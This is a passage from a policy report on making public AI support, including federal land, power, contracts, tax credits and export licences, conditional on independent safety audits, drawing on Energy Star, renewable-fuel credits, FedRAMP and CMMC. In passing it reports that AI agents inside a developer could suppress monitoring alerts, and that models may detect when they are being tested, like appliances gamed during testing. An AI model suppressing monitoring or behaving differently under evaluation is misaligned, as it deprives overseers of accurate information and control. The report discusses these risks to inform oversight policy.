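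The suit came four months after the attack, so it does more to remedy harm than to prevent it. Bonta uses as evidence OpenAI's voluntary disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, while complaining that the company's lack of transparency hides the full extent of the problem. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. A legal duty to report incidents, backed by an evaluator who can see the records, would give them less choice about what to disclose. The FRONTIER Act would still allow lawsuits like this one, because it lets states enforce general laws that do not target AI developers.

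### Cost, delay and paperwork

Some industry groups objected to the Illinois audits. A common argument against such duties is that large companies can absorb the cost and small ones can't. Khan compares the blueprint's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to become a frontier developer. Franklin, by contrast, says the FRONTIER Act covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, not startups.

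The likely cost of an audit matters more than either description. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people, or about half a person-year. At $1 million per person-year, a generous assumption, the labour would cost around $500,000. That work covered one question, not a whole company. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed levy on the largest developers gives a much higher figure, $10 million to $50 million a year. A company at the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold spends an average of about $333 million a year on AI, so an audit would cost 0.15% of that at $500,000 and 3% at $10 million. For a company at the higher threshold, those percentages would be a tenth as large.

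The burden is heavier on the smaller company, but a firm that can spend $333 million a year on AI can probably afford an audit. These sums exclude the developer's own staff time, which may be the larger cost, and evaluators could charge more if many developers needed them at once.

Thresholds that spare small companies can also exempt developers of frontier models. Illinois counts only revenue, so a startup that had spent billions on a frontier model but earned $400 million a year would need no audit. The FRONTIER Act would cover that company because of its spending. However, the Under Secretary may raise the Act's thresholds but not lower them, even though more efficient training could let a company build an equally dangerous model for less. Subsidising audits for new entrants would be a better way to protect competition than leaving their models unexamined, and it would cost little public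 money.

Some of these arrangements are much more likely to slow releases than others. The Illinois audit and the FRONTIER Act's assessments happen on a schedule, and a developer can release a model between them. OpenAI's blueprint would delay releases, but only up to a fixed limit. Anthropic's framework could stop a release altogether, so a mistaken failing result would do a developer the most harm there. When every developer faces the same wait, each loses less ground to its domestic rivals than it would by delaying alone, but foreign rivals outside the rules would still gain.

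The complaint about paperwork is hardest to answer for Illinois's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely follows the California and New York model and adds the audit. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without learning whether the framework is any good. Khan makes the same criticism of the audits in OpenAI's blueprint and adds that they would not check whether a public report was complete or its redactions justified.

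The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this for very large developers, because an IVO would judge whether their safeguards were adequate and the government could see the unredacted report. It does less to check whether the IVO's assessment was careful. The bill lets the Under Secretary order repeat assessments but, unlike the Gujarat experiment, sets no minimum number of them, so a busy or reluctant official could order none.

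## How other industries have tied public money to outside checks

In several other US industries, government contracts, tax credits and consumer rebates already depend on outside checks. Energy Star, the federal label for efficient products, shows unusually directly what such a check adds, because government investigators tried to cheat it.

### Energy Star with and without a third party

In 2010, federal agencies had to buy efficient products, which usually meant labelled ones, and nearly $300 million of public money was going into state rebates for labelled appliances. For most types of product, manufacturers needed only their own figures to obtain the label.

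The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies and 20 products, then applied for Energy Star labels. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 of the products got one. They included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an "air cleaner" whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. A computer monitor got approval in 30 minutes. When officials queried the figures for an implausibly efficient dehumidifier, the fake company repeated them by email and got the label.

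Four of the 20 products needed verification by a third party. GAO's list of results allows a comparison:

| What the programme required | Products | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's word | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Third-party verification | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These numbers are too small to give a reliable error rate, but the cases show why the check worked or failed. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after asking the designated tester, the Home Ventilating Institute, which had never tested it. The air cleaner needed a file number from Underwriters Laboratories, and GAO left that field blank. Officials asked the fake company whether the product met the standard, accepted its assurance and never contacted the laboratory. A government that relies on an AI evaluator should therefore get the report directly from the evaluator rather than from the developer.

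In the earlier example, a subsidy of 300 was meant to get a developer to spend 200 on safety. If unsafe developers passed as often as GAO's products did without a third-party check (14 times in 16) and safe ones passed 95% of the time, being safe would raise the expected subsidy by only about 22.

Energy Star officials replied that they also tested products already on sale and that manufacturers reported each other. Competitors' complaints about LG's refrigerators led to a dispute over testing, and the Department of Energy later ordered LG to remove the label from some models. But these checks came after customers had bought the product, and the official tests covered only high-volume products. AI developers can likewise test each other's public models but not those rivals use internally.

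Even a genuine test could give misleading results. GAO cites earlier findings by *Consumer Reports* and the Department of Energy's inspector general that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate an appliance's energy use during testing. An AI model that can detect that it is being tested poses a similar problem, though its developer may not have intended this.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran Energy Star with the Department of Energy, had begun planning independent testing before GAO published its report. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes the wider overhaul that followed. Since 2011 manufacturers have needed a test from a recognised laboratory and approval from a recognised certification body. The certifiers also retest at least a tenth of models each year. Manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier, but a second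 laboratory can expose a lenient certifier by measuring a refrigerator's electricity use again.

### The auditor that had to replace bad credits

US law requires oil refiners to show that enough renewable fuel enters the national supply. They do this with credits called Renewable Identification Numbers (RINs), which fuel producers generate and refiners can buy. A refiner cannot tell from a RIN whether the producer made the fuel, and some producers sold RINs for fuel that did not exist.

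Under EPA's original "buyer beware" rule, a refiner that bought fake credits had to replace them. Refiners asked for a way to check, and EPA's *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014) set up a voluntary audit programme. Auditors had begun work in 2013 under the proposed rules. The producer usually hires the auditor, who follows a plan that EPA has approved. If audited credits turn out to be fake, the buyer has a legal defence against having to replace them.

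The programme failed early. Between March 2013 and March 2014, Gen-X and Southern Resources and Commodities, two companies audited by Genscape, generated at least 60 million credits for fuel they had never produced or had only reprocessed, according to Kotrba's *Genscape's ability to verify RINs under RFS may be revoked* (2017). National Law Review's *Third Party Auditor May Lose Ability to Verify Renewable Identification Numbers* (2017) reports that EPA found Genscape had verified about 68 million fraudulent credits and had not followed all of its approved plan.

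According to Advanced Biofuels USA's *EPA Seeks to Ban Genscape from Verifying Renewable Fuel Credits*, Genscape said its audits had identified invalid credits that would otherwise have gone undetected. That may be true, but it does not explain the 68 million invalid credits that Genscape passed. Several people went to prison for the fraud, but prosecutors had charged nobody from Genscape when EPA sought to ban the company from verifying credits. Genscape was also a corporate partner of the National Biodiesel Board, a trade body for the industry it audited.

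Unlike most certification schemes, this programme could make the auditor pay for what it had missed. *RIN Auditor Hit* (Neeley, 2017) put Genscape's possible loss at about $68 million, or roughly a dollar per credit. An auditor that could lose that much has a strong reason to visit the factory and check how much fuel it has made.

Enforcement took years. EPA says it gave notice in January 2017, then revoked Genscape's registration in May 2019 and ordered the company to replace the remaining invalid credits. Genscape challenged the replacement order, and the case ended in June 2022 with a settlement that required Genscape, which had by then left the business, to buy and retire 24 million credits over four years.

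The settlement came eight years after the fraud ended. A penalty that distant might do little to deter an auditor from skimping on its work, especially if the auditor expected to pay only part of the penalty.

The programme also covers only roughly 8% of the credits, because it is voluntary and a refiner that trusts its supplier may see no reason to pay more for an audited credit. A voluntary AI certificate could have the same problem.

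### Government purchasing and its assessors

Cloud companies that want to sell to federal agencies generally need authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which began in 2011. The standard lists security controls, with 323 at the middle of three levels. The company hires an accredited assessor, but an agency official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other agencies can then reuse the assessment. An accreditation body and FedRAMP itself oversee the assessors.

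A company that passes must submit the results of monthly scans for security flaws and undergo another assessment every year. Repeated checks suit a product that changes constantly, as AI systems do. But a first authorisation can cost a company more than $1 million, and many have waited a year or longer. In 2025 FedRAMP began a redesign, called 20x, that replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks.

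Authorised services can still have serious security failures. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to read the email of officials at the State and Commerce departments, though Microsoft's service had FedRAMP authorisation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It recommended that FedRAMP carry out special reviews of authorised services after serious incidents. An AI certificate should have a similar rule, so that an event like the attack on Hugging Face would trigger a new review before the next yearly audit.

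The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies a similar idea to defence contractors. The Department of Defense created it in 2020 after its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently follow security rules already in their contracts. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who checks |
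|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled but unclassified information | 110 | An accredited private assessor every three years if the information is defence-related; otherwise the contractor |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | A government team, every three years |

Each contractor hires a private assessor. The Cyber AB, a private body, authorises the assessor firms under a contract that costs the department nothing. A government team tests each firm's security before it can start work. By December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors, and ExecutiveGov reported 103 firms in May 2026.

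Oversight of the assessors was weak. The department had not effectively followed its procedures for checking that assessor firms were eligible, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* (2026). The department's inspector general, DoD OIG (2025), recommended that the Cyber AB confirm within 30 days that assessors and quality control staff worked for the firms it had authorised. An accreditation scheme for AI evaluators would need to check such facts too, particularly if the same few specialists appeared on several firms' applications.

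Small contractors complained most about cost. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration later put the cost per certification at $593,800 for a small firm that needed an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that could assess itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2, DOD CIO Says More*. If the two groups of firms are comparable, a firm would still bear about two-thirds of the cost without an outside assessor, because it would still have to meet and document the security rules. The head of a five-person company told Congress in November 2026 that it had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and the assessment (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

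The evidence on waiting times conflicts. Experts who spoke to ExecutiveGov blamed long waits on a shortage of assessors, and KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* cites an assessor firm that said it was taking bookings well into 2027. But ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* says assessors had capacity for 1,496 certifications in February and completed 125, and attributes the gap to contractors who were not ready. Both companies sell services to contractors, so neither is a neutral source. ISI Defense's capacity figure also looks high, because if the 633 assessors worked in pairs, each pair would have to finish nearly five assessments a month to reach it.

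Whichever explanation is right, GAO found that the department had not planned for a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

The Pentagon began phasing in CMMC on 10 November 2025, starting mainly with self-assessments. Many more contracts would have required outside assessors from 10 November 2026. The Pentagon suspended that phase in July, after government research suggested that it would drive many firms out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). On 3 September it told contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessments from current contracts and tenders, but kept the security rules and self-assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force set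 out short- and medium-term reforms in October. The pause was still in force at the congressional hearing on 18 November.

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, justified the change partly by saying, "Compliance doesn't equal security." That is a fair criticism of any checklist, but it also applies when firms assess themselves against the same checklist, which adds the risk that they score themselves generously. The Cyber AB, which has an interest in keeping outside assessments, defended its market-based approach but accepted that the programme should reduce duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations.

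Contractors have a stronger complaint about scope. The 110 requirements are written down, but the government often marks documents inconsistently, so a contractor cannot tell which information the requirements cover. It may then have to secure its whole system to protect a few files. According to one witness at the November hearing, the task force itself concluded that clearer marking would do most to reduce the number of firms bearing the cost. An AI standard would also have to specify whether it covered research models and versions built for one customer, or developers and evaluators could spend months arguing over it.

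Without an outside assessor, the main deterrent to lying is prosecution. In November 2026 two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had claimed federal money while knowing they did not meet security requirements (Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026)). The government did not have to identify a hack, but the alleged conduct ran from 2018 to 2024, so the penalty came long after the contracts it was meant to protect.

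Private customers may preserve part of CMMC. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by the assessor firm Redspin in which 78% of contractors were continuing towards certification or already had it, and only 23% of the main contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their suppliers. Redspin benefits from demand for certification, and firms that had already spent money on it had reason to call it worthwhile. There is no good evidence that CMMC has reduced successful attacks, because the government suspended the outside checks before most contractors needed one.

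### A tax credit that depends on a threshold

The clean hydrogen credit, section 45V of the US tax code, pays producers according to how much greenhouse gas they emit. Congress created it in 2022. A plant that also meets rules on wages and apprenticeships can claim these amounts for ten years, before adjustment for inflation:

| Emissions per kilogram of hydrogen (kg of CO₂ equivalent) | Credit per kilogram |
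|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | $3.00 |
| 0.45 to below 1.5 | about $1.00 |
| 1.5 to below 2.5 | $0.75 |
| 2.5 to 4 | $0.60 |

The law on the hydrogen tax credit requires an unrelated party to verify the production and the sale or use of the hydrogen. Under rules from January 2025, the producer hires an accredited verifier and files a report with its tax return each year. The verifier must declare, under penalty of perjury, that its fee does not depend on the value of the credit. The tax authority can examine the claim later.

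A plant that makes 10 million kilograms a year would earn $30 million at 0.44 and about $10 million at 0.45. A measurement error of 0.01 could therefore be worth $20 million a year, far more than any verifier is likely to charge. The Gujarat auditors, who reported most plants just inside the pollution limit, faced similar pressure. An AI certificate that released a large grant at a single pass mark would create the same pressure. A government could reduce the reward for a small falsehood by having payments rise in smaller steps.

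A verifier can read a hydrogen plant's meters, but the emissions from its electricity are harder to determine. A plant might buy certificates for solar power while running at night on electricity from gas. The Treasury took more than two years to finish rules on this. From 2030, the rules generally require a plant to match its consumption with clean generation hour by hour. Even a numerical standard can depend on a disputed method, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

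A July 2025 tax law kept the credit but limited it to plants that begin construction before 2028, five years earlier than the original deadline. There is little evidence yet of how well the verifiers work, partly because the final rules are recent and tax returns are confidential.

### What AI has and lacks

None of these programmes uses the arrangement from the Gujarat experiment, in which a central pool paid auditors whom the factories had not chosen. The programmes differ mainly in what the verifier measures and what happens afterwards.

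| Programme | Who hires the verifier | Who watches the verifier | Repeat checks | If the verifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Star since 2011 | Manufacturer | EPA and accreditation bodies | Certifiers retest a sample of models yearly | It can lose recognition |
| Renewable fuel audits | Usually the fuel producer | EPA | Further audits under the approved plan | It can lose its registration; Genscape also had to retire credits |
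| FedRAMP | Cloud company | Accreditation body and FedRAMP | Monthly scans, yearly assessment | It can lose accreditation |
| CMMC level 2 (outside checks paused) | Contractor | The Cyber AB and the Department of Defense | Every three years | It can lose authorisation |
| Section 45V | Hydrogen producer | Accreditation bodies and the tax authority | Yearly report | It risks prosecution if it lied |

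Governments have a measurable standard for only part of what they want to know about AI. An assessor could check how a developer protects its model weights using many of the controls that apply to a contractor's defence files, because the two tasks are similar. The results of capability tests depend more on the method used, and no instrument measures deception the way a meter measures electricity.

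Repeat checks should be easier for a stored AI model than for renewable fuel, which has usually been burned before an investigator arrives. A second evaluator can test the same version of the model if the developer has kept it and grants access. But AI has no rule requiring repeat checks for a fixed share of assessments, like the one Energy Star's certifiers must follow.

Genscape's form of liability would be hard to copy for AI. An auditor can buy a valid fuel credit to replace a bad one, but no evaluator could pay for a $10 trillion disaster. The government could instead hold back part of an evaluator's fee and keep it if a repeat check found a careless error. This would put the evaluator's money at risk within months rather than only after a disaster, though the evaluator would need protection when the science was uncertain.

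Frontier AI needs far fewer verifiers than defence contracting, because they would examine only a handful of developers rather than about 200,000 companies. There is also much less reason to exempt AI developers because of cost. But CMMC could train hundreds of assessors to apply a list of 110 requirements, and no comparable list exists for training people to investigate an AI developer.

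## Which forms of public support for AI could depend on a safety check

Like the cloud companies that go through FedRAMP, AI developers want things from governments, including land, electricity and permission to export. So far governments have mostly granted these without asking how safe the developers' models are. The table lists a suitable safety check for each form of support and what would happen if the government withdrew the support.

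| Support | Suitable check | When | Effect of withdrawal | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Evaluation of the product and the model beneath it | Before purchase and after major updates | Lost sales; the agency needs a replacement | US rules on testing for high-risk uses and on political neutrality |
| Federal land | Security audit of the site; evaluation of models trained there | In the lease, then regularly | Severe, but hard to carry out once the site is running | US order of January 2025, revoked in July |
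| Faster permits | Audit of the company's practices | Before approval | Little once construction is finished | No |
| Power | Audit of the company's practices | Before connection | Idle machines | Only conditions on cost |
| Public computing | Review of the proposed project | Before each allocation | Serious for universities, minor for leading developers | Reviews of individual research projects |
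| Tax credits | Certificate that the company meets a standard | Yearly | A higher tax bill | No |
| Loans and equity | Audit before each instalment | Throughout the project | The next instalment stops | Security conditions for chip makers |
| Export permission | Security audit of the foreign data centre | Before shipment | Lost foreign sales; chips already abroad stay there | US rule of January 2025, dropped in May |

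### The federal sites

On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to offer federal land for frontier AI data centres (*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Federal Register, 2025). Each department was to look for at least three sites and choose developers by the end of June, with construction to begin by January 2026.

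The government offered the companies suitable sites and priority for their permits, but no money. Agencies were to aim to issue the permits by the end of 2025. The companies would pay fair market value for the land, along with the cost of environmental reviews, new power lines and decommissioning.

In return, the companies would accept conditions on the models. An applicant had to describe the training it planned to do at the site and how it would secure the site. The lease would then require it to follow security standards for everything developed or stored there, including model weights. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would help choose those standards. The companies would also have to sign an agreement with the institute to facilitate evaluations of models developed, run or stored at the site, and take part in regular assessments of the models' implications for national security.

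These were among the strongest safety conditions any government had proposed for AI infrastructure, but the evaluation terms had no pass mark. A developer had to cooperate with the institute's tests, but the order did not specify what would happen if the tests went badly. The security terms were closer to a true condition of support, because a company that ignored the standards would be breaking its lease. The order also called for regulations, with penalties, on protecting computer hardware at defence sites.

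The order also left a gap in who had to comply. It let one company own a data centre and another operate it, and placed the evaluation duty on companies that had contracts with the government. A developer that only rented computing power from the operator would have had no contract with the government, so the operator would have had to write the duty into its customers' contracts.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before any developer had signed a lease under it. The replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), offers developers more support with fewer conditions. It provides for financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, for projects that meet any one of several tests, such as committing $500 million or adding more than 100 megawatts of demand. It also directs departments to make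 land available. It mentions national security in general terms and the protection of military bases, but sets no conditions on model weights or evaluations.

By the summer of 2026, the Energy Department had chosen companies for three large sites:

- At Paducah in Kentucky, a former uranium plant, the investment firm Brookfield will develop and run a $100 billion complex with private money. It was still discussing who would use the computers when the department announced the project in July, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026).
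- In Pike County, Ohio, a consortium led by the Japanese investor SoftBank is involved in a much larger project, a 10-gigawatt data center with its own gas-fired power (Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*).
- At Savannah River in South Carolina, the engineering contractor Amentum won the right to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt site. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* lists safety and security reviews among the remaining steps, with no suggestion that they would cover AI models.

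None of these companies is a frontier developer, so the gap in Biden's order would matter even more now. A new condition would have to bind tenants, for example by barring frontier training at the site unless the developer had passed a security audit. It would also have to apply continuously, because Paducah will not be finished until 2031 or 2032 and nobody in 2026 can evaluate the models that will run there.

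The security half of such a condition could use the five security levels for model weights that RAND, an American research organisation, defined in 2024. They range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states' highest-priority operations. RAND thought developers would need government help to reach the top level. A lease on a guarded federal site could provide some of that help and require the developer to use it.

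A developer might not believe a threat to evict it from a $100 billion data centre, because eviction would be so disruptive. Under a phased lease, which Amentum is negotiating, the government could impose a smaller penalty by letting the existing buildings run but withholding land for the next phase until the developer had fixed a problem. The Energy Department can also turn companies away before it signs a lease. It stopped accepting proposals it had solicited for Oak Ridge in Tennessee, as Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now*.

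### The permitting act of December 2026

The House of Representatives passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 1 December 2026 by 249 votes to 176, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk*. The Senate had already approved it, and Trump signed it on 3 December.

The act speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. According to National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), most agencies must decide on outstanding permits within 90 or 120 days of the environmental review, and opponents generally have 150 days to sue. The act's conditions on data centres concern electricity bills. Utilities may not pass the extra cost of serving a data centre to their other retail customers, and must obtain financial guarantees before building the facilities it needs. Neither this summary nor the longer one in Greenberg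 Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) mentions an AI safety condition.

AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* describes the electricity rules as a way to address public concern about data centres. Congress was therefore willing to attach conditions when voters had noticed a cost, but AI safety risks don't appear on a monthly bill as electricity costs do.

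The act also makes it harder for agencies to use permits as leverage. Once a project with a private sponsor has all its federal approvals, agencies may interfere only in certain cases, including fraud, urgent harm and a material breach of the permit's terms. A safety condition would therefore have to be in the permit from the start. But the act also makes a broad exception for action under "any applicable law or regulation", so a later AI safety law might still apply to finished projects.

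A permit is an awkward place for such a condition anyway. An agency reviewing whether a building will pollute a river has no authority over the models inside the building, and the act narrows some of these reviews further. The government has more freedom to choose its terms in a lease or contract, where it acts as a landlord or customer. Congress also sped up permits for everyone, which leaves it with less to offer developers that pass a check.

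### Power

Developers want electricity badly enough to pay for new power stations. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to account for nearly three-quarters of the growth in American power demand from 2026 to 2035. It also thinks the permitting act will leave major bottlenecks, partly because nobody has settled who pays for new interstate power lines (T&D World's *BAAJA to Change U.S. Energy Permitting, but Bottlenecks Remain*).

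Paducah gives a rough idea of what a delay could cost. Brookfield expects about 70% of the $100 billion to go on equipment. If that equipment arrived a year before the power did, and lost its value evenly over five years, it would lose $14 billion in value while idle. A careful company would lose less by postponing its orders, but it would also start earning later.

American states have much of the control over who gets electricity service. The September version of the permitting bill let them award it through a competition instead of first come, first served, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). But the winners would be the projects that most benefited other electricity customers, so a state might struggle to justify counting AI safety. State utility regulators also have no staff who could judge AI safety. They could more easily accept a certificate from a federal body and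 give the holder a better place in the queue.

Britain has similar leverage through its AI Growth Zones, where the government helps data centres get planning permission and grid connections. It selects the zones mainly for their power, land and local benefits, not for the safety of the models that will run there.

### Government contracts

Contracts are the easiest form of support to make conditional, because a buyer can specify what it wants. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These amounts are modest for companies of their size, but a government contract can reassure other customers.

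OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes a safety condition for federal procurement. Agencies would prohibit the use of frontier systems on government devices unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. In sensitive settings, they also could not buy products that relied on an unevaluated model. The second rule avoids the problem that Laufer and colleagues found with checking only the company that adapts a system.

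However, the requirement OpenAI describes is to undergo an evaluation, not to pass one, so by itself it gives developers no reason to become safer. It would still produce information, and an agency could refuse to buy after reading the results. It would demand little more of OpenAI, because CAISI already tests its models before release. The evaluation would cover the system as the government uses it, so it could miss a dangerous model that the developer kept for internal use.

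Government contracts can set requirements for how a model behaves. In the United States, another order of July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and politically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor must pay to remove the system. A government could also make vendors pay for removal when it ends a contract over a failed safety audit.

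OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces a broader set of ideas that the company published in April and calls early and exploratory. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that these ideas include both safety measures (auditing regimes, incident reporting and a stronger CAISI) and public support (investment credits and subsidies for energy infrastructure). A government could make the support conditional on the safety measures, but Salvaggio's account does not describe any link between them.

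Salvaggio mainly objects that OpenAI had helped defeat similar measures. In 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required third-party audits and incident reports, and lobbied the governor to veto the bill. Salvaggio also argues that OpenAI now wants the public to fund safety research that it neglected, since it promised one safety team 20% of its computing power and delivered 1% to 2%.

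Salvaggio concedes that OpenAI may have objected to a state making the rules, or to the details, rather than to audits themselves. The June blueprint fits that reading, because it asks Congress to require audits nationally. But OpenAI's record is a good reason for a government to write the audit into the subsidy agreement, because OpenAI would have less reason to support an audit once it had the subsidy.

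### Public computing

Leading developers have little use for publicly funded supercomputers. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the most powerful in Europe, has about 5,400 AI chips, while a large commercial data centre has hundreds of thousands. The EU's planned "gigafactories", with around 100,000 chips each, would interest more companies. For universities and startups, losing access could end a project, so even a light safety review would have some influence on them, but they do not usually build the most dangerous systems.

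Governments might improve safety more by giving the computing power to evaluators. With it, METR could have run open-weight models to help analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, instead of relying on free credit from the company under investigation. METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission to see the transcripts.

### Tax credits, loans and shares

In AI Frontiers, the law professor Yonathan Arbel calls a set of rewards, including tax credits and purchasing preferences, "catalytic regulation". One proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Arbel points out that drug companies already had money. The credit changed which research they spent it on, and hundreds of new treatments followed.

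One weakness of the comparison is that a regulator had to approve each of those drugs, while safety research has no equivalent test. Arbel thinks developers would have little reason to cheat over a modest credit, but relabelling existing work as safety research would take little effort. Congress could limit this by crediting only spending above the developer's previous level.

Arbel also proposes a tax credit for businesses and individuals that subscribe to a certified AI service, which might be 10% of the price. At that rate, a developer with $20 billion a year in eligible sales and its customers would together gain $2 billion a year, and the amount would grow with sales. Even if all its rivals were also certified, a developer that lost its certificate would have a more expensive service than theirs. Foreign developers that wanted American customers would face the same pressure to be certified.

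Arbel also proposes giving developers with strong safety records priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to public data. This would reward developers for having better safety records than others, which OpenAI's gate does not do. It would work only if the certificate were reliable, and Arbel's suggested criteria include resistance to deception, which evaluators cannot yet measure well.

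The United States already gives data centres a large tax break without a safety condition. Since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately instead of spreading it over about five years. At a 7% discount rate and a 21% tax rate, this saves roughly 2.3% of the equipment's cost. On $500 billion of equipment, the saving would be nearly $12 billion. Congress could reserve the immediate deduction for data centres whose main users have passed a security audit.

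If a loan is paid in instalments, the government can repeat the safety check and refuse the next instalment. Loans matter less to companies that can borrow privately, and the borrower may not be the AI developer. In 2025, for example, the US Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft.

A government that owns shares in a company may have influence over it, but also gains when the share price rises. When the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, it dropped terms in an earlier grant that let it reclaim money and share profits. A government that needs a company to succeed may enforce its own conditions poorly.

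ZEW proposes that the EU pay only after a milestone is met, so there would be no money to reclaim. Donors used a similar method for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, committing $1.5 billion in 2009 to buy doses that met a set specification. The EU could start with targets that an outsider can test, such as a monitoring tool that catches a given share of planted attacks.

### Export permission and a shared project

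Developers and chip makers want foreign customers, but they need a licence from their government for some exports. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have made it easier for approved companies to build data centres abroad if they met strict security standards. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that made possible some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The rule required an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm the chips' performance before they shipped. Testing hardware is far easier than testing whether a model is safe, but the rule shows that export permission can depend on a private evaluator.

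Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, proposed in 2025 that countries should be unable to import advanced chips unless an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. This would put pressure on governments, which could then pressure their developers. The proposal needs cooperation among the countries that make the chips, and China has reason to build its own chips.

Belfield also describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier AI together. Safety checks would be part of running the project, and a company that refused them could lose its place. The partnership resembles backing a single firm in Jensen and colleagues' model, where a large lead can leave more room for safety. It would also concentrate much power in one project, and rivals outside the alliance might race harder to catch up.

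### Public support beside $725 billion

Most public support looks tiny beside the about $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, according to a count made after their first-quarter results.

| Support | Approximate value | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One of the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts | Up to $200 million | 0.03% |
| Exempting Paducah's equipment from a 6% sales tax | $4.2 billion | 0.6% |
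| Immediate tax deduction on $500 billion of equipment | $12 billion | 1.6% |
| Avoiding a year's idle equipment at Paducah | $14 billion | 1.9% |

The last figure is for a single site, so avoiding delays at several could be worth far more than any likely grant. Companies also cannot buy some of what the state controls. A company with $100 billion in the bank still needs permission to connect to the grid, and an extra billion from the government would not get it connected sooner.

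Federal land alone could meet a meaningful share of developers' needs. The three federal sites have plans for 12.8 gigawatts in total. At Paducah's cost of about $56 billion per gigawatt, the four companies' $725 billion would pay for roughly 13 gigawatts, though much of that money goes on other things and the sites will take years to build.

Developers can also build on private land, where federal approval may play only a small part. Legal 500 notes that local support comes first, followed by state and local rules on zoning, siting and permits. A developer that dislikes one state's terms can try another state or go abroad. The federal government's leverage is therefore strongest where it owns the land or can offer power sooner than anyone else.

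For a condition to work, the support has to outweigh the cost of meeting the condition, not the cost of building the data centres. Suppose better security and an audit cost a developer $500 million a year. With the more accurate evaluator from the earlier examples, support worth about $667 million a year would be enough, which is less than 0.1% of the $725 billion total investment.

A condition that delayed releases would be far more expensive. If the delay cost $2.5 billion in lost sales, the support would have to be worth about $3.3 billion, and a developer that feared losing its lead might refuse at almost any price. Governments can therefore probably use support to get better security, records and access for evaluators, but they would need a legal duty for a condition that might stop a release.

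### Paying to build the evaluation industry

Governments can also direct industrial policy at the evaluators. In September 2025, Britain published a plan for third-party AI assurance, which covers testing, auditing and certification. The plan identified four obstacles: uncertain quality, a skills shortage, limited access to information and too little innovation.

The plan brings together experts and industry bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assessors need and set out what information companies should share with them. The government considered accrediting assurance companies but thought certifying individual professionals was more promising for now. Accreditation needs settled standards to judge a company against, and AI has few. An £11 million fund will support new methods of assurance.

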